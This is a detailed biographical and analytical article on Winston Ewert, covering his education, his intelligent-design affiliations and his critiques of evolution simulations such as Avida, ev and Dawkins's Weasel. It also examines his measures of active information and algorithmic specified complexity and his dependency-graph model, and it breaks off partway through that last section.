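# Winston Ewert: career, evolutionary informatics and intelligent-design research

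## Ewert's education, employment and affiliations

Winston Ewert is a software engineer and intelligent-design researcher who earned two graduate degrees at Baylor University, a Baptist university in Waco, Texas. Since 2009 he has published with Robert J. Marks II, a Baylor engineering professor, and William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher; the three wrote *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* (2017). He is known for critiquing computer programs that their makers present as demonstrations of evolution, and for proposing that a diagram of shared modules, like those in software, fits the genes of living species better than a family tree does. More recently he has argued that no algorithm can build one more capable than itself.

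Intelligent design is the claim that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. Its proponents present this as a scientific inference. Scientific bodies, including the US National Academy of Sciences, reject it as science. So did a federal court in 2005, in *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, a case about a Pennsylvania school board that had brought the idea into biology classes. Judge John Jones, quoted by a University of Waikato blogger, reasoned that intelligent design admits supernatural causes, which science does not, and that its central argument, from irreducible complexity, depends on a "contrived dualism" in which any failure of evolutionary theory counts as evidence for design. Irreducible complexity is the biochemist Michael Behe's term for a system of several parts that stops working when it loses any one of them. The judge's second objection is relevant to Ewert because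 much of his early work consists of objections to evolutionary models and offers little direct evidence of a designer.

### Marks, Dembski and the disputed lab

Marks came to Baylor after 26 years at the University of Washington, with a reputation in signal processing and neural networks that was unrelated to intelligent design. Dembski, who holds doctorates in mathematics and philosophy, was known for his work on intelligent design. He proposed "specified complexity" as a mark of design. An outcome has specified complexity if it is improbable and fits a short independent description.

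Dembski had also been at the centre of an earlier dispute at Baylor, which student newspaper editors Briggs and Maalouf described in *BU had role in Dembski return* (2007). Robert Sloan, then Baylor's president, brought Dembski to campus in 1999, and Dembski and a colleague set up the Michael Polanyi Center to study intelligent design. Most of the campus learned of it only when it held a conference in April 2000. The Faculty Senate called for its closure, Sloan refused, and an outside committee recommended that the work continue under another name with faculty oversight. Dembski publicly declared victory over his opponents, refused to retract the statement, and lost the directorship within days. He kept a research post at Baylor until May 2005.

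A year later Marks tried to bring Dembski back. In April 2006 Baylor asked the LifeWorks Foundation, a small family charity run by the Microsoft millionaire Brendan Dixon, for $15,000 to pay a postdoctoral researcher in Marks's group, and received $30,000. The new president, John Lilley, signed the letter of request. Dembski's name was in the attached proposal but not in the letter. He moved into an office in the engineering building that November. On 1 December the dean of engineering, Benjamin Kelley, warned Marks of a "serious situation". A week later Kelley ended the appointment, and Baylor returned the money.

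Baylor's spokeswoman said that the proposal had bypassed academic review, but e-mails that Briggs and Maalouf obtained show that Marks had sent it to the university's research grants office, which passed it to the fundraising department. Still, Marks did not help his case when he wrote that his collaboration with Dembski had been "stealth until others made it visible".

Marks made the Evolutionary Informatics Lab public in June 2007 by launching its website on Baylor's server, according to Baptist Press' *I.D. rift hits Baylor again*. Evolutionary informatics is Marks and Dembski's name for the study of how much information evolutionary and other searches need to succeed. The lab's stated theme, which the Discovery Institute's Evolution News & Views quoted that September, was to separate the information an evolutionary system generates from the information someone supplies from outside. On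 20 July Marks discussed the work in a podcast with Casey Luskin of the Discovery Institute, the Seattle think tank that leads the intelligent-design movement. About a week later Kelley told Marks to disconnect the site, and Baylor took it down in early August.

Baylor called this a matter of procedure. St. Amant (2007), in *New intelligent design conflict hits BU*, reported that, according to officials, professors who post research on the university's server need the backing of their department, school or dean, or must label the work as independent. Marks's lawyer, John Gilmore, replied that Baylor left other professors' sites alone even though they had no disclaimer. At a meeting on 9 August, the two sides seemed to agree on a disclaimer. Baylor's general counsel then asked for further changes, and each side accused the other of breaking the agreement. In WORLD's *Not so fast*, Provost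 Randall O'Brien said Marks had not honoured it, while Gilmore said "somebody didn't like the outcome of that meeting". The site moved to an outside server and stayed there.

Baylor's administration seems to have tolerated the research but refused to associate the university's name with it. Baylor's insistence that content had nothing to do with its actions is hard to accept in full, because Kelley's order mentioned the site's association with intelligent design. Earlier in July, Kelley had also written to Marks that people at Baylor stood to be hurt if the university seemed to be pursuing "bogus" science. The claim of outright suppression, which Dembski and the Discovery Institute promoted, does not fit the evidence well either. In May 2007 Marks had told the dean and the provost in capital letters that another of his grant proposals "DEFINITELY" had implications for intelligent design,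 and Baylor eventually approved that proposal.

So the "lab" that Ewert joined, at the latest by October 2009, was not a Baylor laboratory. It was a website on somebody else's server and a common label for papers by Marks, Dembski and their co-authors. Dembski's salary came from Southwestern Baptist Theological Seminary in Fort Worth. The lab had also sponsored a *Journal of Evolutionary Informatics*, which apparently folded before it published a single issue, according to NCSE's *ENTER BIO-COMPLEXITY*. (NCSE, the National Center for Science Education, defends the teaching of evolution and is a standing critic of the movement.)

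### Degrees

Ewert's first degree was a bachelor's in computer science from Trinity Western University, a Christian university near Vancouver. The only evidence for it is biographical notes, chiefly two profiles titled *Winston Ewert*, one from Academic Influence, an employer of Ewert's, and one from the bookseller AbeBooks. Neither profile gives a year for the degree.

In a 2025 Mind Matters podcast, *Dr. Winston Ewert*, he described how he got from there to Texas. He calls himself a "computer nerd" who became interested in intelligent design through computer simulations of evolution, and says this interest took him to Baylor and to Marks. A minute later he says he was "already on the intelligent design side of things" when he came to the simulations, and was sceptical of them for that reason. The two remarks don't fully agree on which came first, but on either reading he had taken a side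 before he began the work he is known for. This bears on his choice of targets, which were programs that other people had presented as evidence for evolution, but it doesn't make his criticisms wrong, since anyone can check a claim about a program's code against the code.

Baylor's library records date Ewert's master's degree in computer science to December 2010. His thesis, *Studies of active information in search* (Ewert 2010), examined three computer searches to identify the knowledge of the problem that each one exploits. His adviser was Greg Hamerly of the computer science department, not Marks, but the thesis record lists two papers that Ewert had already written with Dembski and Marks. One was for an engineering conference in San Antonio in October 2009, and the other, with George Montañez as a fourth author, was for a 2010 symposium in Tyler, Texas. The collaboration had therefore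 begun outside Ewert's department more than a year before he finished the degree.

He then moved to Marks's. Baylor's regents had approved a doctoral programme in electrical and computer engineering in February 2010, the first doctorate in its School of Engineering and Computer Science. Ewert entered with the first class, a handful of students, and the school's magazine, *Synergy* (2011), profiled him as one of them. He explained his work on search using a face-down deck of cards, where no strategy for finding the queen of spades beats any other because the card could be anywhere. He described himself as working where computer science and computer engineering "touch somewhere in the middle", and said that being in the first class gave him more flexibility.

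The article presents all this as research on search algorithms and does not mention intelligent design. Dean Benjamin Kelley, who had ordered Marks's website taken down less than four years earlier, welcomes readers to the same issue. The 2007 dispute did not stop Marks from supervising a doctorate on a subject that came directly from Dembski.

Ewert received his PhD in August 2013, with Marks as adviser. His dissertation, *Algorithmic specified complexity* (Ewert 2013), reworked Dembski's mark of design as a calculable quantity, and its record again lists two papers he wrote with Marks and Dembski. In a 2014 post on The Panda's Thumb, *Once again, desperately dissing Avida*, a defender of evolutionary biology calls Ewert the first person to earn a PhD in the programme. This may well be right, given the year he entered, but the post is the only source for it, and the blogger gets the programme's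 name slightly wrong.

### Google and Influence Networks

After his doctorate, Ewert worked for two years as a software engineer at Google's campus in Kirkland, Washington, according to Academic Influence. The site also says he was considered the most productive programmer on his team, a claim outsiders cannot check. The Discovery Institute's biography and a publisher-style note at the bookseller Alibris, *Winston Ewert*, confirm only that he used to work at Google. None of these sources gives the years.

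He then returned to Vancouver to work independently. There he joined Erik J. Larson, a computer scientist who later wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), on Influence Networks, a start-up with funding from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Its software was meant to measure influence, and AcademicInfluence.com, a website that ranks scholars and universities, later took it over for that purpose. Academic Influence is the only source for Larson's involvement and the DARPA funding, and it has an obvious interest in this account of its own product's origins. It lists Ewert as an expert in artificial intelligence and machine learning, and as a software engineer.

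Ewert seems to have earned his living in software since 2013. None of these biographies lists a university post, and all his research titles come from the Discovery Institute or a body close to it.

### The Biologic Institute and the Discovery Institute

The earliest of those titles belongs to the Biologic Institute, which its backers set up in Washington state in October 2005 to do research from a design perspective. Douglas Axe, its senior researcher, and a Discovery Institute spokesperson both insisted that it was a separate entity. NCSE's account casts doubt on this. The Discovery Institute provided the startup money, two people on Biologic's staff list were also senior fellows of the Discovery Institute, and Axe had been a fellow there. The list also included Brendan Dixon, whose foundation had paid for Dembski's short return to Baylor and gave the Discovery Institute $700,000 in the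 same year.

In April 2010 the Biologic Institute announced an online journal, *BIO-Complexity*, to test "the scientific merit of the claim" that intelligent design credibly explains life. Several of Ewert's papers appeared in it. NCSE found that the editor-in-chief and 24 of the 30 editorial board members had signed the Discovery Institute's public statement of dissent from Darwinism. Dembski sat on the board. Günter Wagner, an evolutionary biologist at Yale, declined a seat because he thought existing journals could handle the subject and scientists would have too many reasons to distrust this one. NCSE concedes that such ties do not show the editors to be incompetent. But because of these ties, a paper by Ewert in *BIO-Complexity* had probably faced few reviewers inclined to doubt its premise, and its first rigorous criticism was likely to come after publication, from bloggers and other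 outside critics.

In the spring of 2014, Ewert published a critique of five computer models of evolution in *BIO-Complexity* and gave the Biologic Institute as his affiliation. The Panda's Thumb, in a long attack on the paper, pointed out that his name was not on the institute's published list of personnel. The list may have been out of date. The institute plainly regarded his work as part of its own, since that October it presented another *BIO-Complexity* paper, by Ewert, Dembski and Marks, on its website. The Discovery Institute also promoted him. In late April, he discussed the critique on its podcast, in ID the Future's *Dr. Winston Ewert* (2014), with Casey Luskin, whose interview with Marks had set off the trouble at Baylor seven years earlier.

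The Discovery Institute, founded in 1990, is a politically conservative think tank. Its Center for Science and Culture, which carries out its work on intelligent design, says in Stewardship's charity listing, *Discovery Institute*, that it has more than forty academic fellows. Dembski was a fellow for two decades. He resigned in September 2016, when he announced his retirement from intelligent design, but had returned to the subject by early 2021.

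Marks directs a second centre at the institute, the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which deals with minds and machines. Bradley, another Baylor engineer, worked on composite materials made from coconut husks. He too was a fellow of the Center for Science and Culture and a member of the *BIO-Complexity* board.

The Discovery Institute's biography, *Winston Ewert*, as it stood in June 2026, lists him as a senior research scientist at the Biologic Institute and a senior fellow of both the Bradley Center and the Center for Science and Culture. The biography is undated and gives no start dates for these appointments. Only the Biologic Institute affiliation has outside support, from the 2014 paper. The Alibris note mentions only the Bradley Center. It is also unclear whether any of the positions is paid. The titles do not commit Ewert to the views of the people who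 run the centres. He thinks human problem-solving is probably a kind of computation and Marks does not, though this is the question closest to the Bradley Center's purpose.

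## Computer simulations of evolution and active information, 2009–2017

Ewert's published work starts from a result about search, which in computer science means looking through a set of candidates for one that solves a problem. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a proof of the no free lunch theorem, which states that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. In Ewert's example of a face-down deck of 52 cards, finding the queen of spades takes 26.5 looks on average, whatever order the searcher follows, because an order that reaches the queen early in one deal reaches her late in another. Ewert told Baylor University's engineering magazine that useful searches succeed because researchers know something about the search space and exploit it.

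Marks and Dembski measure that knowledge as active information, defined as log2(q/p) bits, where p is the chance that a blind search succeeds and q is the chance that an assisted search does. Turning over one card at random finds the queen with probability 1/52. If someone truthfully says that it is among a particular 13 cards, the chance rises to 1/13. This is four times the original chance, so the hint provides 2 bits of active information, equivalent to halving the deck twice. A misleading hint makes q smaller than p, so the active information is negative.

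The formula for active information compares two probabilities and has no term for the source of the help. A searcher looking for one card among 52 gains 2 bits from a friend who peeked, and also gains 2 bits if a draught happens to blow 39 of the other cards off the table. Yet Marks, Dembski and Ewert, in *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* (2017), describe active information as "the programmer's contribution to success". That description assumes that the help came from the programmer, which the formula does not show, and much of the dispute over Ewert's early work is about this assumption.

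### Avida and the 2003 experiment

Ewert has said that reading Richard Dawkins led him to the subject, according to ID the Future's *Graduate Student Challenges Avida in Scientific Paper* (2010), but he first criticized Avida, research software in which self-copying programs mutate, compete and evolve. Robert Pennock, one of the researchers who used Avida, had already testified in *Kitzmiller*, a case about intelligent design, that evolution was "actually happening" inside it. In *Deconstructing Avida*, Dembski (2009) complained that the main Avida paper never mentioned intelligent design, although Pennock's co-author Christoph Adami had ended a talk on Avida with a slide of Michael Behe and his book.

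That paper was *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues. They began each run with 3,600 copies of a program 50 instructions long. Fifteen of the instructions let it copy itself and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors replaced, inserted or deleted instructions. The programming language had 26 instructions, of which only nand was a logic operation, returning 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. The researchers gave extra computing time to any program that performed one of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings, which let it reproduce faster. The reward doubled with each additional nand a function required, from a factor of 2 for the simplest to 32 for the hardest. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree. It requires at least five nands, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it by hand had 19 instructions.

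EQU evolved in 23 of 50 runs. When the researchers rewarded only EQU and none of the simpler functions, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations produced more programs (about 21 million each, against 12 million). EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations in which one or two of the simpler functions earned nothing. The evolution of EQU therefore depended on rewarding some simpler functions, but not any particular one.

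Lenski and colleagues also tested the first program to perform EQU in one lineage by replacing each of its 60 instructions in turn with a blank. EQU disappeared in 35 cases, and 22 of those 35 instructions also served simpler functions. EQU depended on the mutation just before it, even though that mutation had disabled one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. In *Evolving Complex Stuff* (2004), a blogger at The Panda's Thumb pointed out that such programs meet Behe's definition of irreducible complexity exactly, since the function stops when the program loses any one of several parts.

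### Dissecting Avida

Ewert, Dembski and Marks responded in October 2009 with a conference paper, *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic*. They did not dispute the results but argued that the rewards for simpler functions were "stair step active information", which the designers had built in and which accounted for Avida's success. To show this, they removed some of the steps, removed instructions that interfered, and replaced Avida's population with a single program. Their search, which they call a ratchet, discards any mutation that lowers the program's fitness.

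The 2017 book estimates that about one in a trillion random programs of 85 instructions performs EQU, which makes the problem worth 39.9 bits. It measures a search's efficiency by dividing those bits by the number of instructions the search executes before it succeeds. The table gives the result per instruction, in billionths of the 39.9 bits, so higher numbers mean a more efficient search.

| Rewards removed | Avida's population | Ratchet |
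|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 25.30 |
| XOR, NOR | 1.36 | 16.26 |
| XOR, NOR, AND_N, OR | 0.62 | 6.72 |
| XOR, NOR, AND_N, AND | 0.52 | 8.05 |

Performance falls down each column as the steps disappear, which agrees with what Lenski and colleagues had found. In each row, the ratchet is 11 to 15 times as efficient as Avida. Marks, Dembski and Ewert conclude that evolution is a poor way to extract the information in the rewards. But the ratchet also works by mutation and selection, with a population of one, and the abstract that Dembski reproduced calls it "a simple evolutionary strategy". The comparison shows that a large population is an inefficient way to solve this problem on a computer, not that something other than mutation and selection solved it.

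The experiment with fewer instructions has a similar weakness, because a language pared down to one task will make that task easy. The lab's online program *Minivida* is a simplified version of Avida that lets users switch instructions and rewards on and off. With everything switched on, one run found EQU after 13.4 million programs, and another had not found it after 600 million. With only the instructions that EQU needs, a run took fewer than 40,000 programs, and even blind search succeeded within 20,000. The authors infer that Avida's other instructions were clutter that slowed the search until success looked impressive. However, Avida's programs must also reproduce, and *Minivida* ignores or only partly implements the instructions for copying.

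Their estimate of EQU's difficulty is more useful, and it supports the other side. If one program in a trillion performs EQU, a blind search through 12 million programs should succeed about once in 84,000 runs. Avida succeeded in nearly half of its runs. Mutation and selection working on graded rewards produced this gain of roughly 15 bits (Avida's programs vary in length, so the figure is inexact), and the gain vanished without those rewards. Both sides accept this much. Lenski and colleagues had foreseen the charge that they "stacked the deck", and answered that building on useful simpler functions is "precisely what evolutionary theory requires". Marks, Dembski and Ewert reply that, in that case, evolution requires intelligent design.

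### Hidden strings, binding sites and Steiner trees

In his master's thesis, Ewert presented the Avida analysis alongside analyses of two other searches. One searched for a hidden string of letters, and the other for a way to encode a binary string with a perceptron, a device that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. He found that all three searches worked by using information specific to the problem, often inefficiently.

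His 2010 paper with Montañez, Dembski and Marks also dealt with the hidden string. The searcher submits a guess and learns its Hamming distance, the number of wrong letters, but not which letters are wrong. Dawkins's well-known Weasel program uses this kind of feedback to breed the line "Methinks it is like a weasel" from random letters. Ewert devised a better method that first submits strings made of a single repeated letter, which reveal how often each letter occurs, and then tests positions one by one, trying the most common letters first. In a demonstration in the book, it found the Weasel phrase in 77 guesses, while an evolutionary search needed about 3,500 at its best setting. The authors call such single runs anecdotal, but the difference is unsurprising because Ewert's method remembers past answers and the evolutionary search does not.

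In *BIO-Complexity* in December 2010, Montañez, Ewert, Dembski and Marks analysed ev, Tom Schneider's model of how binding sites (the places on a genome where a protein attaches) evolve. They found that ev's perceptron, the part that reads the genome, favours outputs that are nearly all zeros or nearly all ones, and ev's targets are mostly zeros. Coin flips would produce 256 zeros in a row once in 2^256 attempts, while random genomes fed through ev produce them about once in 650, a gain of 247 bits.

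This is a discovery about the program, and probably the best analysis in the series. It also fits badly with the phrase "the programmer's contribution". Marks, Dembski and Ewert concede that Schneider probably did not intend this part of ev as a source of information, though they add that he would have had nothing to publish if ev had failed. So by their own account, a mechanism can strongly favour an outcome without anyone intending it to.

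The third analysis, in 2012, was of a program by Dave Thomas, a New Mexico critic of intelligent design. The program tackles Steiner's problem, which is to connect a set of fixed points with the shortest possible network, adding extra junctions where they help. On The Panda's Thumb (2006), Thomas explained that he had chosen this problem because his program, unlike Weasel, needs no details of the solution. In *War of the Weasels* (2010), he describes how the program then outperformed an intelligent-design representative in a public contest. He challenged critics to find the exact code that smuggled in the answer.

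Ewert, Dembski and Marks took up the challenge. In an abstract reprinted in Pos-Darwinista's *Subindo a Árvore de Steiner* (2012), they wrote that genetic algorithms like this one succeed by drawing on "the programmer's prior knowledge". Their "smoking gun" was a line that picks a random number of junctions, followed by one that replaces it with the maximum, four, and carries the comment "over-ride!!!". Thomas had clearly tuned his program by hand, but setting the number of junctions to the maximum is far from solving the problem, since the program must still find where to put them and what to connect. The override also comes from the C++ version, while Thomas's most detailed results, as Ewert, Dembski and Marks note, came from the Fortran version.

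### The 2014 survey

Ewert wrote the next paper, *Digital irreducible complexity*, alone. It examined Avida, ev, Thomas's program, a geometric model by Suzanne Sadedin, and Adrian Thompson's "digital ears", which evolved on a reconfigurable chip. Ewert concluded that none of them had produced an irreducibly complex system without help. The notes to his ID the Future interview that April quote his prediction that such systems "will not generally evolve apart from intelligent aid". The exception for intelligent aid makes the prediction very hard to refute. Every simulation has a programmer, and if choosing an evolvable problem counts as aid, no simulation could be evidence against the prediction.

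Ewert had three complaints about Avida, which The Panda's Thumb quoted at length in its reply. He said that Avida's parts were too simple, that nobody had tried to show they were all necessary, and that its makers had picked a function because it would evolve.

Ewert used "too simple" to mean too probable. He reasoned that a system counts as irreducibly complex only if chance could not have assembled it in the number of attempts available. An Avida run involves about 50 million organisms, and the smallest system that could count as having several parts has three. If each part has the same probability r, chance should produce the whole system about once in a run when 50,000,000 × r³ = 1, which makes r about 1/368. Each part must be rarer than that. Avida has 26 instructions, so any one of them turns up with a probability of about 1/26, which is 14 times the threshold. For Sadedin's model,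 with 50,000 organisms, the threshold is 1/37.

The blogger at The Panda's Thumb replied that Ewert had changed the criteria partway through the argument. Behe's definition does not require each part to be improbable. Ewert defended the requirement by pointing out that Behe's parts are typically proteins, which are themselves elaborate, and that even the hammer of a mousetrap, Behe's favourite example, needs precise bends. Under Ewert's rule, however, no protein could be irreducibly complex, because proteins are built from only 20 amino acids. Casey Luskin and others in the movement had written that proteins are irreducibly complex.

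The blogger was also right about two facts. Ewert wrote that EQU "requires" 19 instructions, but that is the length of the shortest program anyone had written by hand, and the 23 successful lineages performed EQU in 23 different ways. Lenski and colleagues also tried to show which parts were necessary by blanking out one instruction at a time, and they found 35 necessary instructions in one lineage.

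The threshold also doesn't apply to those 35 parts, because it was calculated for three. For n parts, the same reasoning requires each part's probability to be below the inverse nth root of 50 million. That is about 1/19 for six parts, so an Avida instruction, at 1/26, already qualifies. For 35 parts, the threshold is about 0.6. The blogger erred in the opposite direction by calculating a chance of about 3 in 10^50 for assembling one particular set of 35 instructions, although he had just argued that many other programs would work. The one-in-a-trillion estimate from Ewert's own group avoids both mistakes, and it also makes EQU very unlikely to arise by chance in a run of 50 million organisms.

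Thomas also complained on The Panda's Thumb (2016) that, in the survey, Ewert had replaced Steiner's problem with a much simpler one, minimum spanning trees, and then attacked that. Minimum spanning trees connect the points without adding junctions.

Ewert's third complaint holds up better than the other two. He objected that Avida's makers chose a function with useful intermediate steps, when the question is whether real biological features have such steps. The blogger answered that the real world is full of gradients, which is true in general but doesn't establish that a path existed to any given structure. Avida can't establish that either. The experiment does show that mutation and selection can build a system with many indispensable parts when useful intermediate steps exist, which the strong form of Behe's argument denied. When Marks, Dembski and Ewert returned to Avida in 2017, they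 based their case on the stair steps and the program's tuning, and did not use the 1/368 threshold.

### Where a fitness landscape gets its information

*Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* collects these critiques and generalizes from them. According to the Christian apologist Sean McDowell (2017), the book aims to show that simulations fail to demonstrate how blind processes generate information, and that they work only if someone adds information along the way. Marks, Dembski and Ewert write that if the models do capture the Darwinian process, "we must conclude that evolution is guided by an intelligence".

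The problem is the step from models to nature. Someone has to write everything that goes into a model, including the law of gravity in a weather forecasting program, but this does not imply that the natural process needs a designer. Avida's programmers supply a fitness landscape, a rule that assigns a degree of reproductive success to every possible program. In nature, chemistry, climate and other organisms determine which organisms reproduce.

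Active information does not need a designer in simple physical cases. Suppose rain falls on a valley of about a million square metres with a pond of one square metre at its lowest point. A square metre chosen at random is the pond with probability of about 2^-20, but water running downhill reaches it nearly every time. Under the definition of active information, gravity and the slope of the ground supply about 20 bits.

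One of the book's own examples supports the same conclusion. NASA engineers evolved an antenna using software that simulates how antennas behave. The authors class this software as a source of information. Engineers wrote it, but the laws of electromagnetism determine which antennas work well, and the software is useful only as far as it reproduces those laws. A commenter under Dembski's 2009 post made much the same point about Avida, arguing that its instructions and rewards play the role of physics and chemistry, and its starting population plays the role of the Big Bang. The commenter added that the critique had not found anyone adding information while the program ran.

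Marks, Dembski and Ewert reply with an argument they call the search for a search. If a good fitness landscape explains why evolution succeeds, something must explain the good landscape, and they calculate that finding one by blind search is exponentially harder than the original problem. The calculation treats all possible landscapes as equally likely. Almost all of them are noise, in which the fitness of one genome does not predict the fitness of its neighbours. In real landscapes, however, most offspring with a new mutation live about as well as their parents, because a slightly altered protein usually folds and reacts in much the same way. The assumption of equal likelihood leaves out this physical regularity, so the large number it produces is not evidence that the regularity is insufficient to explain a good landscape.

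Experiments are needed to determine how smooth real fitness landscapes are, and over what distances. The book cites one relevant result, from Douglas Axe of the Biologic Institute, who reported rugged landscapes when he altered amino acids on the outside of enzymes. Such evidence could count against particular evolutionary histories, but an active-information figure cannot, because it only restates how far a search outperformed chance. The question of why the universe has regular laws at all concerns physics, and a person could accept a designer as the answer while still accepting everything biologists say about mutation and selection.

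## Specified complexity and the dependency graph of life, 2012–2024

Active information measures how well a search performs, but in his doctorate Ewert studied how to measure the meaningful information in a finished object. Neither of the two standard measures does this. Shannon information measures improbability, so a page of random letters scores at least as high as a page of prose. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and it is also highest for noise. Reversing it, so that a short description counts as information, gives high scores to trivial patterns such as a long row of zeros. Ewert wrote in his abstract that some improbable events and some easily described objects convey no information.

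His solution was to require both properties at once, as Dembski's specified complexity does. In a 2012 chapter, Ewert, Dembski and Marks defined algorithmic specified complexity as

ASC(X, C, P) = −log₂ P(X) − K(X|C)

X is the object and P(X) is the probability that a proposed chance process would produce it, so the first term is the object's improbability in bits. C is the context, which is background knowledge such as a dictionary. K(X|C) is the length of the shortest program that produces X when it can use C as input. An object scores high if it is very improbable under P but has a short description.

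For 100 flips of a fair coin, every sequence has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the first term is always 100 bits. A description of 100 heads in a row needs little more than the number 100, which takes about 13 bits in the chapter's encoding, so the score is about 87. A typical random sequence has no description shorter than itself. Its description needs 100 bits for the flips and about 13 for the length, so the score is about −13. These description lengths and scores leave out a small constant for the program that reads the description.

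High scores are rare under P. The chance of scoring α or more is at most 2^(−α), or about one in a thousand for 10 bits. If X scores at least α, the definition gives P(X) ≤ 2^(−α) × 2^(−K(X|C)). Adding this up over every such X, the total probability is at most 2^(−α) times the sum of the 2^(−K(X|C)) terms. That sum cannot exceed 1 as long as no description is the beginning of another, because random coin flips produce a particular description of K bits with probability 2^(−K), and only one description can come up at a time.

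No one can calculate K exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every object. The bound still holds, because any description someone finds is at least as long as the shortest one, so using it can underestimate the score but not overestimate it.

The choice of context matters more. Ewert and his co-authors scored the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" against random typing. It scored −11 bits with only the alphabet as context and 25 bits with the 615,100 word forms of the Oxford English Dictionary. They accept that a specially chosen context can give any object a high score, and reply that information depends on context for people too, since Arabic looks like scribble to someone who cannot read it. But the bound holds only for a context fixed independently of the object. They also concede that almost no specification in biology is independent in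 this sense, because people know about flight only from having seen animals fly, but they think it is easier to keep a context independent.

Function can also shorten a description. A program could go through every possible building plan, discard plans for buildings that would collapse, and print the 5,000th that remains. If few plans remain, that number is much shorter than the plan. The program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity does not count running time. The measure can therefore apply to machines and proteins, which have no simple repeating pattern.

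### What a high score rules out

A high score is evidence only against the stated P. If P instead describes a two-headed coin, the same 100 heads have probability 1, so the first term drops to zero and the score falls from 87 to −13.

The chapter has a less extreme example, a random sequence of 1,000 bits in which ones are twice as common as zeros. The authors give it a score of 343 bits against a fair coin, but they seem to have calculated the entropy with natural logarithms instead of base 2. The correct score is about 62 bits. A fair coin would still have less than a one in a billion billion chance of producing a score that high, even though the sequence is random. Against the biased coin that produced it, the sequence scores about −20 bits.

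They also applied the formula to proteins and got about 256 bits. They started from Douglas Axe's estimate that as few as 1 in 10^77 sequences may perform a specific function, and treated this as the fraction that fold. Nearly all of the 256 bits is that estimate converted into bits. Their P assumes that each DNA base is chosen at random with equal probability, though they say that "according to the Darwinian model of evolution, the bases are not uniformly chosen". Judging whether the protein could have evolved would require its probability given mutation, inheritance, selection and the sequences that existed beforehand. Nobody has calculated that probability for a real protein, and the formula doesn't provide a way to do it.

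### The Game of Life

In *Algorithmic Specified Complexity in the Game of Life*, Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2014) tried the measure on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change according to known rules. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules produce patterns that sit still, blink, travel across the grid or emit other patterns. Small patterns turn up in random starting grids, and hobbyists have built very large ones by hand.

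The authors wrote a small language for describing what a pattern does, in which each symbol takes five bits. The description of the glider, for instance, amounts to "the smallest pattern that reappears one cell down and one cell right after four steps". They used the chance that random bits would spell out the pattern directly as the improbability term.

| Pattern | What it does | Improbability (bits) | Description (bits) | Score |
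|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stays still | 13 | 26 | −13 |
| Blinker | Alternates between two states | 11 | 40 | −29 |
| Glider | Travels diagonally | 20 | 52 | −32 |
| Eater | Absorbs a glider and recovers | 29 | 134 | −105 |
| Gosper gun | Emits a glider every 30 steps | 196 | 111 | 85 |

No pattern's true score is below −21, because one can always describe a pattern by quoting it in full. The results mostly match experience. Blocks, blinkers and gliders, which are common in random grids, score below zero. The gun and the larger travelling patterns score high, and the authors knew of no reports of those travelling patterns arising at random.

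One weakness is that the short descriptions work only if each pattern is the smallest that fits. Ewert and colleagues acknowledge that smaller oscillators may exist. If a smaller pattern also fits, the description must include a number to pick out the right one, which lowers the score.

The second weakness concerns P. The authors assumed that the rules of the game do not make interesting patterns much more probable than random bits would. One oscillator, called unix, broke the bound by appearing more often than its score allowed. Since the bound is a theorem, the fault had to lie in the assumed probabilities. The authors acknowledge this and note that the discrepancy was less than a factor of ten. People can discover such an error in the Game of Life by running millions of random grids, but biologists cannot rerun the history of life to check an assumed P.

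### Critics and the second edition of *The Design Inference*

Sean Devine criticized Dembski's method for detecting design on similar grounds in *Zygon* in 2014. Algorithmic information theory already had a universal test of randomness, the Martin-Löf test, and Devine argued that no workable test could do better. For coin flips, Ewert's score is close to what the Martin-Löf test measures. Devine also objected that Dembski eliminates natural explanations before chance. An object that fails a test of randomness has some kind of order, which natural laws commonly produce.

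The computer scientist Tom English, a long-standing critic of the lab, objected that simple computation can increase algorithmic specified complexity. For example, a program that changes every tail to a head turns 100 random flips into 100 heads and raises the score from −13 to 87. The gain disappears if P describes the whole process, including the program. That is a fair defence of the formula, but anyone who applies it to biology must then use a P that includes natural selection.

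Ewert's work on description length contributed to the second edition of *The Design Inference*, which he and Dembski published in 2023. In the first edition (1998), Dembski defined a specification as a pattern that someone could identify independently of the event, to exclude patterns made up afterwards to fit it. Critics complained that this was vague. The second edition relies on short descriptions instead. This is an improvement because there are few short descriptions, which limits the patterns that anyone could fit to an event afterwards.

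The method works well on one of Dembski's original examples. Nicholas Caputo, a county clerk in New Jersey, was supposed to draw lots for the top line of the ballot, and Democrats got it 40 times out of 41. By the formula in Ewert's chapter, that result scores about 25 bits against a fair draw, which puts its probability below one in 30 million. The exact chance of a result at least that lopsided is about one in 50 billion. The inference is convincing because the law required a fair draw, so everyone knows which P to test, and because cheating by clerks is a familiar alternative to chance. The second edition covers evolutionary biology at much greater length than the first, but in evolutionary biology the right P is itself in dispute.

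### The dependency graph of life

In his 2018 *BIO-Complexity* paper, "The Dependency Graph of Life", Ewert proposes a pattern that design should leave behind and looks for it in data, rather than arguing that something could not have arisen by chance.

Biologists attribute the way species fall into groups within groups to common descent. Ewert's alternative explanation comes from programming, his trade. Programmers reuse code by putting it into modules, which can depend on other modules, and a diagram of these links is a dependency graph. In his model, a module is a set of gene families (groups of related genes), and a species has the genes of every module it depends on, directly or indirectly. A tree is a special case in which no species or module depends on modules from two separate branches. A dependency graph can therefore look much like a tree while allowing, say, an "echolocation"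 module that bats and dolphins share.

Suppose eight species sit on a tree that splits evenly three times, and one gene family occurs only in species 1 and species 8, at opposite ends. In the tree model, a family arises once and lineages can later lose it, so the common ancestor of all eight must have had this one, and four branches must have lost it: those leading to species 2, to 3 and 4, to 5 and 6, and to 7. In a dependency graph, species 1 and 8 instead share a module that contains the family.

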